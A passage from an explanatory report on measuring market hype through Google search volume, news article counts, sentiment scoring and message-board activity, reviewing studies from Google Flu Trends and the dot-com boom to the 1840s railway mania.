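Google Trends cannot show how large this effect is, because it publishes no search counts. But changes in who uses Google have probably distorted the index before. In many countries, the share of searches about science has fallen over the past two decades. Moon and Barlev cite a likely explanation, that Google's early users were unusually interested in science and technology and the wider public joined later. If technology enthusiasts are now the first to leave for chatbots, the index for new technologies will fall for a similar reason.

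Google excludes the background searches that its own AI features run to put together an answer, so these do not inflate the index. But the index does not correct for the follow-up searches that people no longer make after reading the answer. Searches for a chatbot's name could also fall while its use grows, because many people probably type "ChatGPT" into Google just to reach the website and stop once they have the app. Figures for website visits and app use are a useful check.

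### Google Flu Trends

The best-known failure of search data is Google Flu Trends, which estimated how much flu there was in the United States from what people searched for. Ginsberg and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, using an automated procedure to build a model from 45 searches. They checked it against figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which came out up to two weeks late. They hoped searches would reveal an outbreak before doctors' reports did.

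Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, examined what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. In February 2013 the journal Nature reported that the service's estimate of the share of doctor visits due to flu-like illness was more than double the CDC's. The estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, according to a passage of the paper quoted in BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*. Lazer said the estimate at one winter's peak was 130 per cent above the true figure.

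One likely cause is that people who were not ill searched for flu symptoms because flu was in the news. Google's search suggestions, which have appeared as people type since 2008, may have added to the error. Hölzl and colleagues note that a suggested search can become more common just because people accept the suggestion. Similar errors could occur in a technology boom, when a headline about falling AI shares prompts people who own none of them to search Google.

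Google closed Flu Trends in 2015, but its search data had been useful. Lazer and colleagues showed that combining Google's estimates with the CDC's slightly old figures worked substantially better than using either alone. Djorno and colleagues found that search data could also improve forecasts of hospital admissions for flu, but only after cleaning. Adding raw Google Trends data made the forecasts worse than leaving searches out, while the cleaned data made them 58 per cent more accurate nationally and 24 per cent more accurate at state level. To clean the data, they grouped related terms to get rid of zeros, smoothed the series using only past data, and removed long-run trends.

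Flu models are relatively easy to correct in this way because flu returns every winter and the CDC publishes a weekly figure that researchers can check them against. Technology booms are rare, and investors may wait years to learn whether prices were justified.

### Counting articles

To measure news coverage, researchers pick a set of outlets, find the articles that mention a company or technology, and count them by day. Most of the errors come from the matching. "AMD", for example, is both a chip company and the currency code for the Armenian dram. In *The Hype Index*, Cao, Wunkaew and Geman (2025) describe such false matches in earlier work, which they reduced by using a news service that tags articles with the companies concerned.

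Reprints also make news coverage harder to measure. If 40 newspapers print the same agency story, a researcher can count it 40 times or once. Counting every copy better measures how many readers could have seen the story, while counting it once better measures how much reporting journalists did. In *A Hype-Adjusted Probability Measure for NLP Stock Return Forecasting*, Cao and Geman (2024) removed near-identical articles so that a few events would not dominate their data.

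News archives also grow, and when a database adds outlets, its count of articles about a technology rises even if journalists write no more about it. Dividing by the total number of articles corrects for that but has the same problem as Google's index, because a technology's share of the news will drop during an election even if coverage of it holds steady.

### Scoring the tone

Counting articles doesn't show whether coverage is favourable. The oldest automatic method for measuring tone uses lists of positive and negative words. With P positive words and N negative ones, a common score is (P − N) ÷ (P + N), which runs from −1 to +1. In the invented headline "Chipmaker's losses narrow as demand fears ease", a typical list would count "losses" and "fears" as negative and perhaps "ease" as positive, giving a score of −0.33 even though the news is good. Word lists also misclassify sarcasm and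 words with a technical meaning, such as "liability" in accounting.

VADER, the program that Truong used on tweets about ChatGPT, is somewhat subtler. It rates words from −4 to +4, adjusts for things like negation and exclamation marks, and adds up the results. It then converts the total, s, into a score between −1 and +1:

score = s ÷ √(s² + 15)

VADER gives a short post with a total of 2 a score of 0.46. It gives a long article with a total of 20 a score of 0.98, even if the article is milder sentence by sentence, because length alone pushes the score towards the extremes. VADER was designed for social media, but Cao and Geman applied it to financial news about 30 chip companies.

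The average score depends on how much each article counts. Cao and Geman criticise an earlier formula that used only the numbers of positive, negative and neutral articles, so an article scoring −3 counted the same as one scoring −0.1. They also worried that Nvidia, the AI chip company, would dominate the average, since it had 24.52 per cent of the sector's news but, by their figures, only 8.64 per cent of its value. If articles about Nvidia averaged 0.5 and all the others 0, the sector would score 0.12 when weighted by news and 0.04 when weighted by value.

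However, that 8.64 per cent is Nvidia's weight in an investment fund that caps its largest holdings, and it is far below Nvidia's true share of the sector's value. Nvidia was worth about $3 trillion in mid-2024. If that had been 8.64 per cent of the total, the 30 companies together would have been worth about $35 trillion, several times their real value. Nvidia's true share of the value was probably higher than its share of the news.

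Researchers can also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, whether a headline is good or bad news. A model can consider the whole sentence, so it should recognize "losses narrow" as good news. But its answers can change with the wording of the instructions or the version of the model, which makes it hard to keep measurements consistent over several years. Researchers also have to specify whose point of view matters, since a bank's plan to replace staff with AI may please its shareholders and alarm its employees.

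Hindsight is a more serious problem for forecasting. A model trained on text from 2025 has already processed articles about Nvidia's rise, which may influence how it scores a headline from 2023. Its scores would then seem to predict share prices that its training data already covered. Researchers can reduce this risk by removing names and dates or, more safely, by scoring only articles published after the model's training data end. Whichever method they use, they should also have people score a sample of the same articles.

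### The Hype Index

Cao and colleagues built a measure of hype that ignores tone altogether. The Hype Index is a company's share of the news coverage of all the companies in the S&P 100:

Hype Index = articles mentioning the company ÷ articles mentioning any company in the group

A second version allows for size by dividing that share by the company's share of the group's market value, which is the total price of all its shares:

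Adjusted Hype Index = share of coverage ÷ share of market value

A company with 10 per cent of the coverage and 5 per cent of the value scores 2, which means it gets twice the coverage expected for its size. A score of 1 means coverage is in proportion to size.

The two versions ranked technology companies very differently between December 2023 and April 2025. Information technology had about 19 per cent of the coverage, almost as much as finance, which had the most. But its adjusted score was 0.52, the lowest of the eleven sectors. Real estate had the highest score, 3.12, with 1.4 per cent of the coverage. Cao and colleagues advise comparing each sector with its own past instead of treating the scores as absolute levels of hype.

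The adjusted version is still a poor gauge of a bubble because prices are part of the formula. If the company in the example keeps 10 per cent of the coverage while a rising share price lifts its share of the value from 5 to 8 per cent, its score falls from 2 to 1.25. A crash has the opposite effect. Adjusted scores for technology companies rose sharply in August 2024, which Cao and colleagues attribute to the market's fall and a steep drop in Intel's share price.

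Counting an article once for each company it is tagged with also distorts the index on days of market-wide news. Suppose a company normally has 40 of the day's 400 mentions, or 10 per cent. If ten extra articles about interest rates are each tagged with all 101 companies in the data, the total rises by 1,010 and the company's own count by 10. Its share drops to 50 in 1,410, or 3.5 per cent, even though it appeared in more articles than usual.

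Cao and colleagues conclude that long departures from proportional coverage often come before large price moves, but they did not directly calculate how changes in the index relate to later market moves.

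## What search volume says about share prices

Researchers have tested whether Google searches help predict share prices. The best-established finding is that when searches for a smaller American company jump, its shares tend to do slightly better than similar shares for about two weeks, then lose most of the gain within a year.

*In Search of Attention* (Da, Engelberg and Gao, 2010) covers the 3,606 companies that belonged to the Russell 3000, an index of the largest American companies, at any time between January 2004 and June 2008. It tracks weekly Google searches for each company's ticker, the short code that identifies its shares on an exchange, because someone who types "AAPL" probably wants to know about the shares, while someone who types "Apple" may want a phone. About 7 per cent of the tickers had other meanings, such as BABY and GPS, but dropping them hardly changed the results.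 For 44 per cent of the company-weeks, Google gave no usable figure because too few people had searched. Those were probably mostly small companies, where the link between searches and share prices is strongest, so the missing data may make the link look weaker than it is.

### The size of the effect

To pick out unusual interest, Da and colleagues compared each week's searches with the recent norm:

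Abnormal search = log(this week's searches) − log(median of the previous eight weeks' searches)

If a company's index has a median of 20 over the previous eight weeks and then rises to 30, the result is log(30 ÷ 20), or about 0.41. A rise from 40 to 60 gives the same result, so the measure works for both famous and obscure companies. One unusual week among the eight barely affects the median.

The people searching seem to be mostly retail investors. American trading venues must publish monthly figures on the ordinary orders they receive, which come mainly from private customers. When searches for a company rose by 1 per cent, these orders rose by about 0.1 per cent. At Madoff Securities, which paid brokers for orders and tended to get those of less-informed customers, the rise was 0.26 per cent.

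The table shows how share prices moved, relative to those of similar companies, after search volume jumped by one standard deviation, which is a fairly ordinary amount.

| Time after the jump | Extra return |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | +0.19% |
| Week 2 | +0.15% |
| Week 3 | +0.04% |
| Week 4 | −0.02% |
| Weeks 5 to 52 | −0.29% |

On a $10,000 holding, this is a gain of about $34 in two weeks and a loss of about $29 over the rest of the year. Trading costs could easily use up the gain, especially for small companies, whose shares cost more to trade.

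The effect appeared only in the smaller half of the companies. The companies at the centre of a technology boom are often among the largest, so this study gives little reason to expect a surge in searches for them to predict where their share prices will go next. Even in week 1, abnormal search and the other variables in the model together explained only 1.4 per cent of the differences in returns between companies.

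The rise is better established than the reversal. Over the whole period, the later fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, although it was significant among the smaller companies. The loss in weeks 5 to 52 was only 0.05 per cent up to the middle of 2006, but 0.58 per cent in the following two years.

Searches might also predict returns because they reflect good news early, for example when customers like a new product. To check this, Da and colleagues added searches for each company's main product to the model. Ticker searches still predicted higher returns, while product searches predicted very slightly lower ones. Real news should also raise the price permanently, so their interpretation depends heavily on the reversal, and its weakness before 2006 is a problem.

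Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Investor Sentiment and Stock Returns During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a study of Indian companies from 2012 to 2017 in which higher search volume was followed by higher returns over the next one or two weeks. It also cites Takeda and Wakao, who linked higher search volume to more trading but found little sign that it raised prices.

### Why looking leads to buying

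The usual explanation comes from Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, who study retail investors. These investors can buy any share that catches their eye, but they can generally sell only shares they already own, because few of them sell short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later.

Suppose 1,000 people look up a company and 50 of them own its shares. If 20 per cent of the owners sell and 4 per cent of the other 950 people buy, there are 10 sellers and 38 buyers. Attention therefore produces net buying even when owners are much more likely to trade than everyone else, and it can do so after bad news as well as good. The extra buying causes price pressure, a temporary rise unrelated to the company's value, and the price drifts back once the buying stops.

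An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public, is a good place to look for this effect, because hardly anyone who looks up the company beforehand owns shares to sell, and short selling is usually difficult in the first days of trading. Da and colleagues had enough search data for 185 IPOs between 2004 and 2007. Searches rose by about 20 per cent in the week of the offering and returned to normal two or three weeks later.

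Shares gained an average of 17.0 per cent on their first day when searches had jumped in the week before the offering, compared with 10.9 per cent when they had not. After adjustment for news coverage, the size of the offering and other factors, a one-standard-deviation jump in searches still added about 3 percentage points to the first-day gain.

Some of these gains did not last. Among the IPOs with large first-day gains, those people had searched for heavily did 1.6 per cent worse on average than similar companies between the 5th and 52nd weeks. The median of these companies did 19.5 per cent worse, so a few big winners raised the average. IPOs with large first-day gains but no jump in searches did 7.6 per cent better on average than similar companies.

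People may search for an IPO because they already expect its price to jump. Da and colleagues tested this by adding professional forecasts of each first-day gain to their model, which hardly changed the result. Such expectations would also not explain why the heavily searched shares did badly later. But searches are a fairly weak guide to first-day gains. On their own, they explained about 5 per cent of the differences between IPOs, while a company's decision to raise or lower its price shortly before the offering explained about 23 per cent.

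### When professionals pay attention

Fund managers face a different choice, since they hold many more shares and can sell short. They also tend to use Bloomberg terminals, which cost more than $20,000 a year, instead of Google. Ben-Rephael, Da and Israelsen (2016) measured institutional attention in *It Depends on Where You Search* using records of what people read and searched for on these terminals. They counted a spike when activity on a company was far above its level over the previous 30 days.

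Spikes in institutional attention and jumps in Google searches often come on different days, and each explains less than 2 per cent of the variation in the other. Institutional attention, measured by Bloomberg activity, helped predict later Google searches, but not the other way round.

The two kinds of attention also go with different price movements. Share prices usually keep drifting in the direction of the news for some time after companies report results or analysts change their recommendations. Ben-Rephael and colleagues found that when professional attention spiked on the day of the news, the price moved further that day and then drifted very little. Without a spike, the drift was substantial. An investor who bought after good news and sold short after bad news would have earned 0.63 to 0.95 per cent over the next five to ten trading days, but only on news that professionals had overlooked.

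A large price move could have drawn the professionals' attention, rather than the other way round. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test on results that companies announced after the market had closed, too late to affect that day's price, and found much the same thing. Google searches did not speed up the adjustment. Professional attention therefore seems to bring news into prices sooner, while retail attention can temporarily push prices away from where the news would put them.

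### Forecasting the whole market

Effects on single companies could cancel out across the market, for example if retail investors sell one fashionable share to buy another. Da, Hua and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do in *Market Returns and a Tale of Two Types of Attention*. For each day from July 2004 to December 2019, they averaged abnormal searches for individual tickers, giving bigger companies more weight. They did the same with Bloomberg spikes from 2010.

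A one-standard-deviation rise in average retail attention was followed by a market return 0.23 per cent lower over the next week, whereas single companies' shares rose after a jump in searches. The difference is probably due to timing. Google's day overlaps with the next day's trading, so the researchers left that day out and measured returns from the second day to the sixth. If retail investors push the market up almost immediately, this method would capture only the fall that follows.

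The fall was larger when retail buying should have more influence. It was 0.29 per cent when traders expected an unusually volatile market, compared with 0.06 per cent when they did not. It was 0.76 per cent when short selling was unusually expensive, which makes it harder for professionals to bet against retail buyers. The researchers also used days when sensational news distracted people from the market, so that retail attention dropped for reasons unrelated to shares. The link with later returns held, which supports the idea that attention affects prices rather than accompanying some other cause.

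Professional attention predicted the market only before scheduled events, such as Federal Reserve meetings and employment figures. Before these events, a one-standard-deviation rise in attention was followed by a market return about 0.19 per cent higher. Da, Hua and colleagues suggest that professionals pay most attention to news that could move the whole market, and that investors earn higher returns for holding shares through that risk. If so, the attention is a sign of risky days and does not cause the gain.

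Retail attention also passed an out-of-sample test. Da, Hua and colleagues refitted their model on a moving window of 500 days, and it beat a forecast based on average past returns by 1.49 per cent. They estimated that an investor would pay 2.26 per cent a year for the information, after trading costs. This is the strongest forecasting result of its kind, but the benchmark was easier to beat than a forecast from past prices alone. The measure of professional attention failed the same test except before scheduled news.

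The result is also hard to reconcile with the earlier one. Large companies dominate a weighted average, whereas Da, Engelberg and Gao found price pressure only among the smaller half of the companies in their sample. Something else may be affecting the largest shares, such as changes in the public's interest in the market as a whole.

When the researchers replaced their average with searches for the names of market indices, the results were weak and inconsistent. Searches for a broad subject, such as the name of a technology, may therefore also be unreliable for forecasting the shares connected with it.

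### Searching for the next concept

One group of researchers did use a broad search term related to investment fashions. In China, newspapers and websites group shares by themes such as the 2008 Beijing Olympics, new energy or the internet, and call them "concept stocks". Shanghai Maling, a maker of canned food, became an internet concept stock after it set up a website in 1998 to sell its products. Its main business was still canned food, but its share price more than tripled in the seven weeks to 18 February 2000, then fell by 46 per cent within four months.

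ap Gwilym, Hasan and colleagues, in *In Search of Concepts*, collected weekly Google searches in mainland China for the Chinese phrase meaning "concept stocks" from 2004 to 2011. They removed the part of the movement that went with searches for "stock" in general or with the time of year, and treated the rest as a measure of people's appetite for speculation. It tended to rise in weeks when more people opened share-dealing accounts, which suggests that it measured roughly what they wanted.

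More people searched for concept stocks after a good week for the market. About two weeks after a one-standard-deviation rise in those searches, the main Shanghai index returned roughly 0.5 per cent less than it otherwise would have. As the price-pressure explanation predicts, the effect was much smaller for B shares, a separate class in which retail investors are less important.

Of these studies, this one is the closest to technology hype, but its results are fragile. Past returns and searches together explained at most 2 per cent of the variation in weekly returns. The Shanghai result was significant at the usual 5 per cent level at first, but only at the looser 10 per cent level after the researchers added economic data to the model. They also tested the relationship on the same years they used to fit it. The search term covered every theme at once, so a surge in searches could not show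 which theme was overpriced or whether it was a technology.

Google was also the smaller search engine in China, with about 26 per cent of the market in 2007, compared with 60 per cent for Baidu. After Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in March 2010, its data predicted returns much less well, while Baidu's data began to predict them. The finding is more credible because it reappeared in a second source, but an investor relying on Google alone would have lost much of the signal.

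### The "debt" strategy

In 2013, Preis, Moat and Stanley reported that a simple trading rule based on Google searches for the word "debt" would have earned large profits between 2004 and 2011. They applied it to the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies. The rule compares this week's searches for a word with their average over the previous few weeks:

- If searches are above the average, sell the index short for the next week.
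- If searches are below the average, buy the index for the next week.

The idea is that people search for worrying words before they sell shares. It sounds sensible, and the finding that "debt" performed best was appealing just after a financial crisis.

Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed (2013), in *Predicting financial markets with Google Trends and not so random keywords*, pointed out that the second-best word in the original study was "color". Its t-statistic of 2.2 was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.3 for "debt", but newspapers reported only "debt". Some of Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed's own irrelevant words, such as "bone cancer" and "Moon Patrol", scored higher than either. When they applied the rule to a fund that tracks a broader index and measured each week's return from Monday to Friday, "debt" was no longer among the three best finance words.

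The more words a researcher tries, the more likely it is that at least one will look significant by luck alone. If each word with no predictive value has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant and the words are independent, the chance that at least one of n such words will look significant is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Worthless words tried | Chance that at least one looks significant |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
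| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99% |

Preis, Moat and Stanley tested roughly a hundred words. If none of a hundred words had any predictive power, the best would still have a t-statistic above 2.3 or below -2.3 about 89 per cent of the time. Searches for related words move together, so there were effectively fewer independent tests, but 2.3 is still unremarkable for the best result. To keep the overall risk of a false result at 5 per cent across a hundred tests, a researcher should require a t-statistic of about 3.5.

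Trying different lengths for the average adds more attempts. Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed tried lengths from 2 to 30 weeks, which gives 29 versions of the rule for every word. Researchers may not report every version they try, and readers then cannot tell how many there were.

The original test also used information that nobody had at the time. Preis, Moat and Stanley took words from issues of the Financial Times published up to 2011, then used them to simulate trades from 2004 onwards. The simulated trades before the financial crisis could therefore draw on words that became important only during it. Reliable Google Trends data were also not available until August 2008. Trading costs of 0.02 per cent a trade, over 104 trades a year, come to about 2 per cent a year, which Challet and Bel Hadj Ayed estimated would cut the profits by about a fifth.

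They then ran a more careful test, in which neither the finance words nor their lists of illnesses, cars and games predicted the index. They did report promising results from other words applied to other assets, and concluded that the search data contained some information. But they left the details to an internal company report, so the claim is hard to check. Their follow-up study compared search data with past prices and found no clear advantage in the searches.

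### Twitter's mood and the Dow

An even more famous claim, made in *Twitter mood predicts the stock market* (Bollen, Mao and Zeng, 2010), rests on only 15 days of trading. The researchers collected 9.9 million tweets from 2008 and kept those in which people described their feelings, with phrases such as "I feel". They gave the tweets seven scores, one comparing positive with negative words and six measuring moods they called Calm, Alert, Sure, Vital, Kind and Happy.

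They ran 49 Granger tests of whether each of the seven scores helped to predict the Dow's daily changes, using one to seven days of past values. Only the score for the mood Calm passed consistently, at two to five days. Luck could produce this pattern. The seven tests for a single mood overlap heavily, so a mood that happened to match the market during the period would probably pass several of them.

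Bollen and colleagues then trained a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict whether the Dow would rise or fall each day. They tested it on the trading days from 1 to 19 December 2008.

| Information given to the network | Days right out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Past values of the Dow only | 11 |
| The Dow and the positive-negative score | 11 |
| The Dow and Calm | 13 |
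| The Dow, Calm and Happy | 12 |
| The Dow, Calm and Kind | 11 |
| The Dow, Calm and Alert | 9 |
| The Dow, Calm and Vital | 9 |
| The Dow, Calm and Sure | 7 |

Thirteen days out of 15 is 86.7 per cent. The paper's abstract gives 87.6 per cent, which is impossible over 15 days, so two digits were probably swapped. Bollen and colleagues compared the result with coin tossing, which would do this well less than 1 per cent of the time. A better comparison is with the network that used only the Dow's past values, which got two fewer days right than the network that also used Calm. Even if Calm were useless and the network's true success rate were 11 in 15, the network would still get 13 or more days right about one time in five. The researchers also tried seven sets of mood data and highlighted the best.

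Lachanski and Pav (2017), in *Shy of the Character Limit*, tried to reproduce the result. They bought the tweets from Twitter, including some from 2007 and early 2008 that Bollen and colleagues had left out without explanation. The original scoring program was private, so they built their own measures of calmness. One of these showed some connection with the Dow within the original dates, but it was mostly too weak to be statistically significant. The connection disappeared when they added the earlier tweets. They suspected that the original dates had been chosen, perhaps unintentionally, because those dates gave a good result.

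Their attempt was not an exact copy, so it cannot prove that the original Calm score was worthless, but there are other reasons to doubt the score. Pav calculated that a trader who consistently predicted the Dow with 86.7 per cent accuracy would have a Sharpe ratio (return above a safe investment, divided by volatility) of more than 8, far above anything in published research on timing the market. Derwent Capital Markets, a hedge fund that hired Bollen and Mao as consultants, closed less than a year after it started. It auctioned its assets for about £120,000, against a guide price of £5 million.

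Later work suggests that Twitter is of more limited use. *The Effects of Twitter Sentiment on Stock Price Returns* (2015) found that the tone of tweets helped to predict returns, under a Granger test, for only three companies. The number of tweets helped to predict the size of price movements, up or down, for a third of the companies. In *Web Search Queries Can Predict Stock Market Volumes* (2012), Bordino, Battiston and colleagues linked searches to how much people trade. Attention seems to be a better guide to how heavily a share will be traded and how much its price will move than to whether the price will rise.

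### Why the horizon is so short

The most reliable results cover the few days or weeks after a jump in searches. Da, Engelberg and Gao did find a reversal over a year, but that is an average over 48 weeks, so it doesn't show when prices fell. Their data cover thousands of companies over four years, which gives plenty of evidence about what happens after searches jump. But the data include only one peak in the American market, in October 2007, so they give almost no evidence about how booms end.

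Over longer periods, searches have tended to move with the market. In China, searches for concept stocks rose and fell with the Shanghai index through the boom that peaked in 2007 and the slump that followed. *Collective Attention and Stock Prices*, a study of searches for the companies in the S&P 100, found that searches peaked during financial turmoil but had no firm general link with the market's next move. Searches for information technology companies alone showed no firmer link.

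The way researchers measure abnormal searches also hides a boom. Suppose searches for a company grow by 3 per cent every week for a year, ending almost five times as high as they started. After the first two months, the eight-week formula gives about 0.13 every week, so the third month looks the same as the eleventh. If searches then level off at their peak, the measure falls to zero within five weeks, whether the boom has ended or only paused.

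## The press and message boards in the dot-com boom

Google Trends data begin in 2004, too late for the dot-com boom, so researchers study it through newspapers and the early internet forums where investors discussed shares. They have found that news and online talk mostly followed share prices. The wording of the news and the number of posts sometimes helped predict the next day's trading, but they account for little of the boom.

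The Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, rose nearly sevenfold in just over five years and then lost 78 per cent of its value.

| Date | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|
| End of 1994 | 752 |
| End of 1996 | 1,291 |
| End of 1998 | 2,193 |
| End of 1999 | 4,069 |
| 10 March 2000 (peak) | 5,049 |
| End of 2000 | 2,471 |
| 9 October 2002 (lowest point) | 1,114 |

The Nasdaq Composite did not close above its 2000 peak until April 2015. Private investors joined the boom in large numbers. Members of investment clubs pool their savings to buy shares, and the number of these clubs in the United States rose from about 7,000 in 1990 to about 37,000 in 1999. By then the six largest online brokers had more than 12 million accounts, according to New York University's Stern School of Business.

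### What newspapers wrote about internet companies

Bhattacharya, Galpin and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of the Media in the Internet IPO Bubble*, read all the news published between 1996 and 2000 about 458 internet companies that had gone public and 458 similar companies in other industries. They classified each of the 171,488 news items, about 187 per company, as good, neutral or bad news.

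Reading the articles avoids the mistakes that word lists make with phrases like "losses narrow". But knowing about the crash could affect how someone classifies a cheerful article from 1999. The comparison group matters because the whole market was rising and newly listed companies always attract some coverage.

News about the internet companies was more positive than news about the other companies while internet shares were rising steeply, and more negative while they were falling. Bhattacharya and colleagues also report in an earlier version of the paper that the internet companies got more coverage. These differences don't prove that the press inflated the boom, since a company whose shares have tripled has more good news to report and one running out of cash has more bad news.

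Bhattacharya and colleagues examined how much of the difference in returns between internet shares and others could be explained by media coverage. They measured returns from 1 January 1997 to 24 March 2000, which they took as the market's peak. The S&P 500 index of large American companies peaked that day, two weeks after the Nasdaq. Internet shares returned 1,646 percentage points more than the others, and media coverage could explain only 2.9 per cent of that difference, or about 48 points.

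Coverage can explain a large gap in returns only if the two groups got very different coverage and prices responded strongly to it. Suppose an internet company had 30 more good news items than its counterpart over the whole period, and each item raised its price by half a per cent. Ignoring compounding, the extra news would add 15 percentage points to its return. To explain the whole gap, each item would have to add about 55 points, which is far too much for an ordinary news story.

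Prices responded to news, but weakly. In the earlier version, the researchers calculated "net news", the number of good items minus the number of bad ones. In a Granger test, net news helped predict later returns in both groups, but the effect was smaller for the internet companies, especially during the boom. Investors seem to have partly discounted the positive coverage, perhaps because there was so much of it.

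This is good evidence against the idea that people bought shares in particular internet companies because newspapers praised them. It is weaker evidence about the press as a whole, because the researchers counted news about individual companies and would have missed the effect of general articles about how the internet was going to change everything. Such articles could have raised the price of every internet share, including those of companies that reporters hardly mentioned.

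### A gloomy column and the next day's prices

Daily data give a better idea of which came first. Tetlock (2007), in *Giving Content to Investor Sentiment*, studied columns from 1984 to September 1999 in "Abreast of the Market", a daily Wall Street Journal feature that explained why American share prices had moved. A word-counting program sorted the columns' words into 77 categories, and Tetlock combined these into a single pessimism score, which depended mostly on words about bad prospects, weakness, failure and falling. To avoid hindsight, Tetlock set each year's category weights using the previous year's columns.

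When pessimism in the column rose by one standard deviation, the Dow Jones index fell by an extra 0.081 per cent the next day and recovered 0.068 per cent over the following four days. On a $10,000 holding, that is a loss of about $8, with nearly $7 regained within a week. The recovery suggests that gloom led some people to sell and that prices rose again once they had finished, since real bad news about companies should have kept prices down.

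The column described events that people on the trading floor had already seen. Its writers usually started work between 2:30 and 3 p.m., before the market closed. To check whether investors were just slow to react to the column, Tetlock also left out price changes before 10 a.m. the next day. The fall was still 0.062 per cent.

Prices affected the column too. After the Dow fell by 1 per cent, pessimism rose by 5.8 per cent of a standard deviation. Put together, the two results give a rough idea of how much the column could have amplified a fall:

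0.058 × 0.081% ≈ 0.005%

So a 1 per cent fall made the next column gloomier, which in turn led to a further fall of about 0.005 per cent, or one two-hundredth of the original. Shiller's account of bubbles needs much stronger feedback than this. But the calculation covers one column over a couple of days, and hundreds of outlets repeating the same story for months might have a larger effect.

The effect was larger during the boom years. A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism went with a fall of 0.074 per cent over three days from 1992 to 1999, compared with 0.033 per cent from 1984 to 1991. This is consistent with more people trading on mood in the 1990s. But Tetlock's data stop six months before the Nasdaq peaked, so they cannot show whether the column turned gloomy before the dot-com crash. Tetlock notes that pessimism was unusually high before the crash of October 1987, but that is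 a single case.

Tetlock also simulated a trading rule that bought the Dow for one day whenever the column had unusually few negative words compared with the previous year, and sold it short for one day whenever the column had unusually many. The rule made 7.3 per cent a year before trading costs and was profitable in 12 of 15 years. But it traded on about two days in three and earned an average of only 0.044 per cent each time, so fairly small costs could wipe out the profit.

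The column's wording led the market by about a day, and most of the effect was gone within a week. Trading was heavier the day after both very gloomy and very cheerful columns, as it tends to be after jumps in searches.

### Adding ".com" to a company's name

During the boom, many companies adopted internet-style names, though a new name alone gives investors no reason to value a company differently. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that, over the ten days around the announcement of the new name, these companies' shares gained about 74 per cent more than would normally have been expected.

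The gain was similar whether a company did most of its business on the internet or almost none. In earlier years, companies that changed their names had gained an average of only 1.62 per cent over the 21 days around the announcement, which is small enough to be luck, and their shares later lost it again. A new name does not always help during a boom, either. *What's in a Name*, a study of 107 listed Australian companies that changed their names between 1995 and 1999, found some evidence that their shares did worse, particularly after major changes. The sample included both internet names and other kinds.

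In the American case, investors were apparently paying for the label. Rau explains on a personal website that in hot markets investors go crazy and buy companies with even a vague connection to the fashionable industry. The Chinese cannery that became an internet share by setting up a website is an extreme example.

A typical company would probably have gained less than 74 per cent from a new name, because managers chose whether and when to rename their companies, and those who expected the biggest reaction had the most reason to do it. Some investors may also have taken the new name as a promise to move into internet business, which would have given them new information about the company. But that explanation fits companies with no internet business better than those that already had plenty, and both gained about as much.

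The gain also lasted longer than attention alone would suggest. When searches for a share jump, its price usually rises a little and then falls back. Cooper and colleagues found no later decline and described the increase in value as permanent, though they could only show that it lasted for as long as they followed the shares. A share that rose from $10 to $17.40 because of its new name and then fell by 78 per cent, like the Nasdaq, would have ended at $3.83.

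The two studies measured different things, so a new name could add 74 per cent in ten days even though years of news coverage explained little of the difference between internet and other shares. A new name moved a company into the group that investors were overpaying for, whereas another flattering article about a company already in the group changed little. Counting articles about individual companies may therefore miss most of the hype, and the names companies choose for themselves might be a better sign of it. The Eccles School, the business school where Cooper teaches, notes that companies have added words such as "crypto" to their names since the dot-com boom.

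### Message boards

Investors in the late 1990s could also talk to each other on online message boards. Sites such as Yahoo! Finance had a separate board for each share, where anyone could post a comment. Newspapers reported that these posts could move prices. Tumarkin and Whitelaw (2001), in *News or Noise*, gave two possible explanations. The posts might contain new information, or people might be using them to manipulate the price.

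Antweiler and Frank (2004), in *Is All That Talk Just Noise*, collected more than 1.5 million messages about 45 companies, all of them members of either the Dow Jones Industrial Average or a Dow Jones index of internet shares. They used a program to rate how "bullish" each message was, meaning how strongly its author seemed to favour buying. They also controlled for Wall Street Journal stories, to avoid attributing the effects of ordinary news to the message boards.

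The messages helped predict volatility, or how much a share price moves in either direction. They also helped predict returns, but the effect was too small to matter much to an investor. Trading was heavier when posters disagreed.

An example shows why volatility is much easier to predict than the direction of a share's price. If a share that normally gets 100 posts a day suddenly gets 1,000, half urging people to buy and half urging them to sell, many people are probably about to trade, and the price is likely to move. But the posts don't show whether it will rise or fall. Even if 700 of them urged people to buy, that might not help predict the direction, because many of their authors would have bought already.

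The message boards were probably a fair sample of the views of day traders, who buy and sell shares within a single day. In an earlier version of the study, Antweiler and Frank found that the posts reflected those views. When the number of posts rose, trading increased afterwards, especially in the small trades that private investors make.

Das, Martinez-Jerez and Tufano (2005) analysed 170,000 message-board posts about four shares from July 1998 to January 1999. According to a summary by LeCompte, who reviews investment research, the tone of the posts tracked price movements and did not predict returns. Four shares over seven months is a small sample, but the result fits the larger study.

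The number of posts may be more useful over longer periods. *Internet Stock Message Boards and Stock Returns* (Antweiler and Frank, 2002) examined more than 35 million messages posted on Yahoo! Finance between 1999 and 2001. The most discussed shares were unusually volatile and then did unusually badly, even allowing for each company's size, its recent performance and how easily investors could trade its shares. This resembles the fall that follows a jump in searches.

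However, the Nasdaq crashed in the middle of those three years. Many of the most discussed shares were probably internet shares, which would have done badly after March 2000 regardless of how many people posted about them. A fair test would compare the most and least discussed companies within the internet sector, and repeat the comparison in years without a crash.

### Railway shares in the 1840s

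Older booms are a useful check because newspapers were almost the only source of information for most investors at the time. In Britain, promoters launched more than 1,000 railway companies in 1844 and 1845. An index of railway shares doubled between the middle of 1843 and the summer of 1845, fell sharply that autumn and ended the decade well below its 1843 level.

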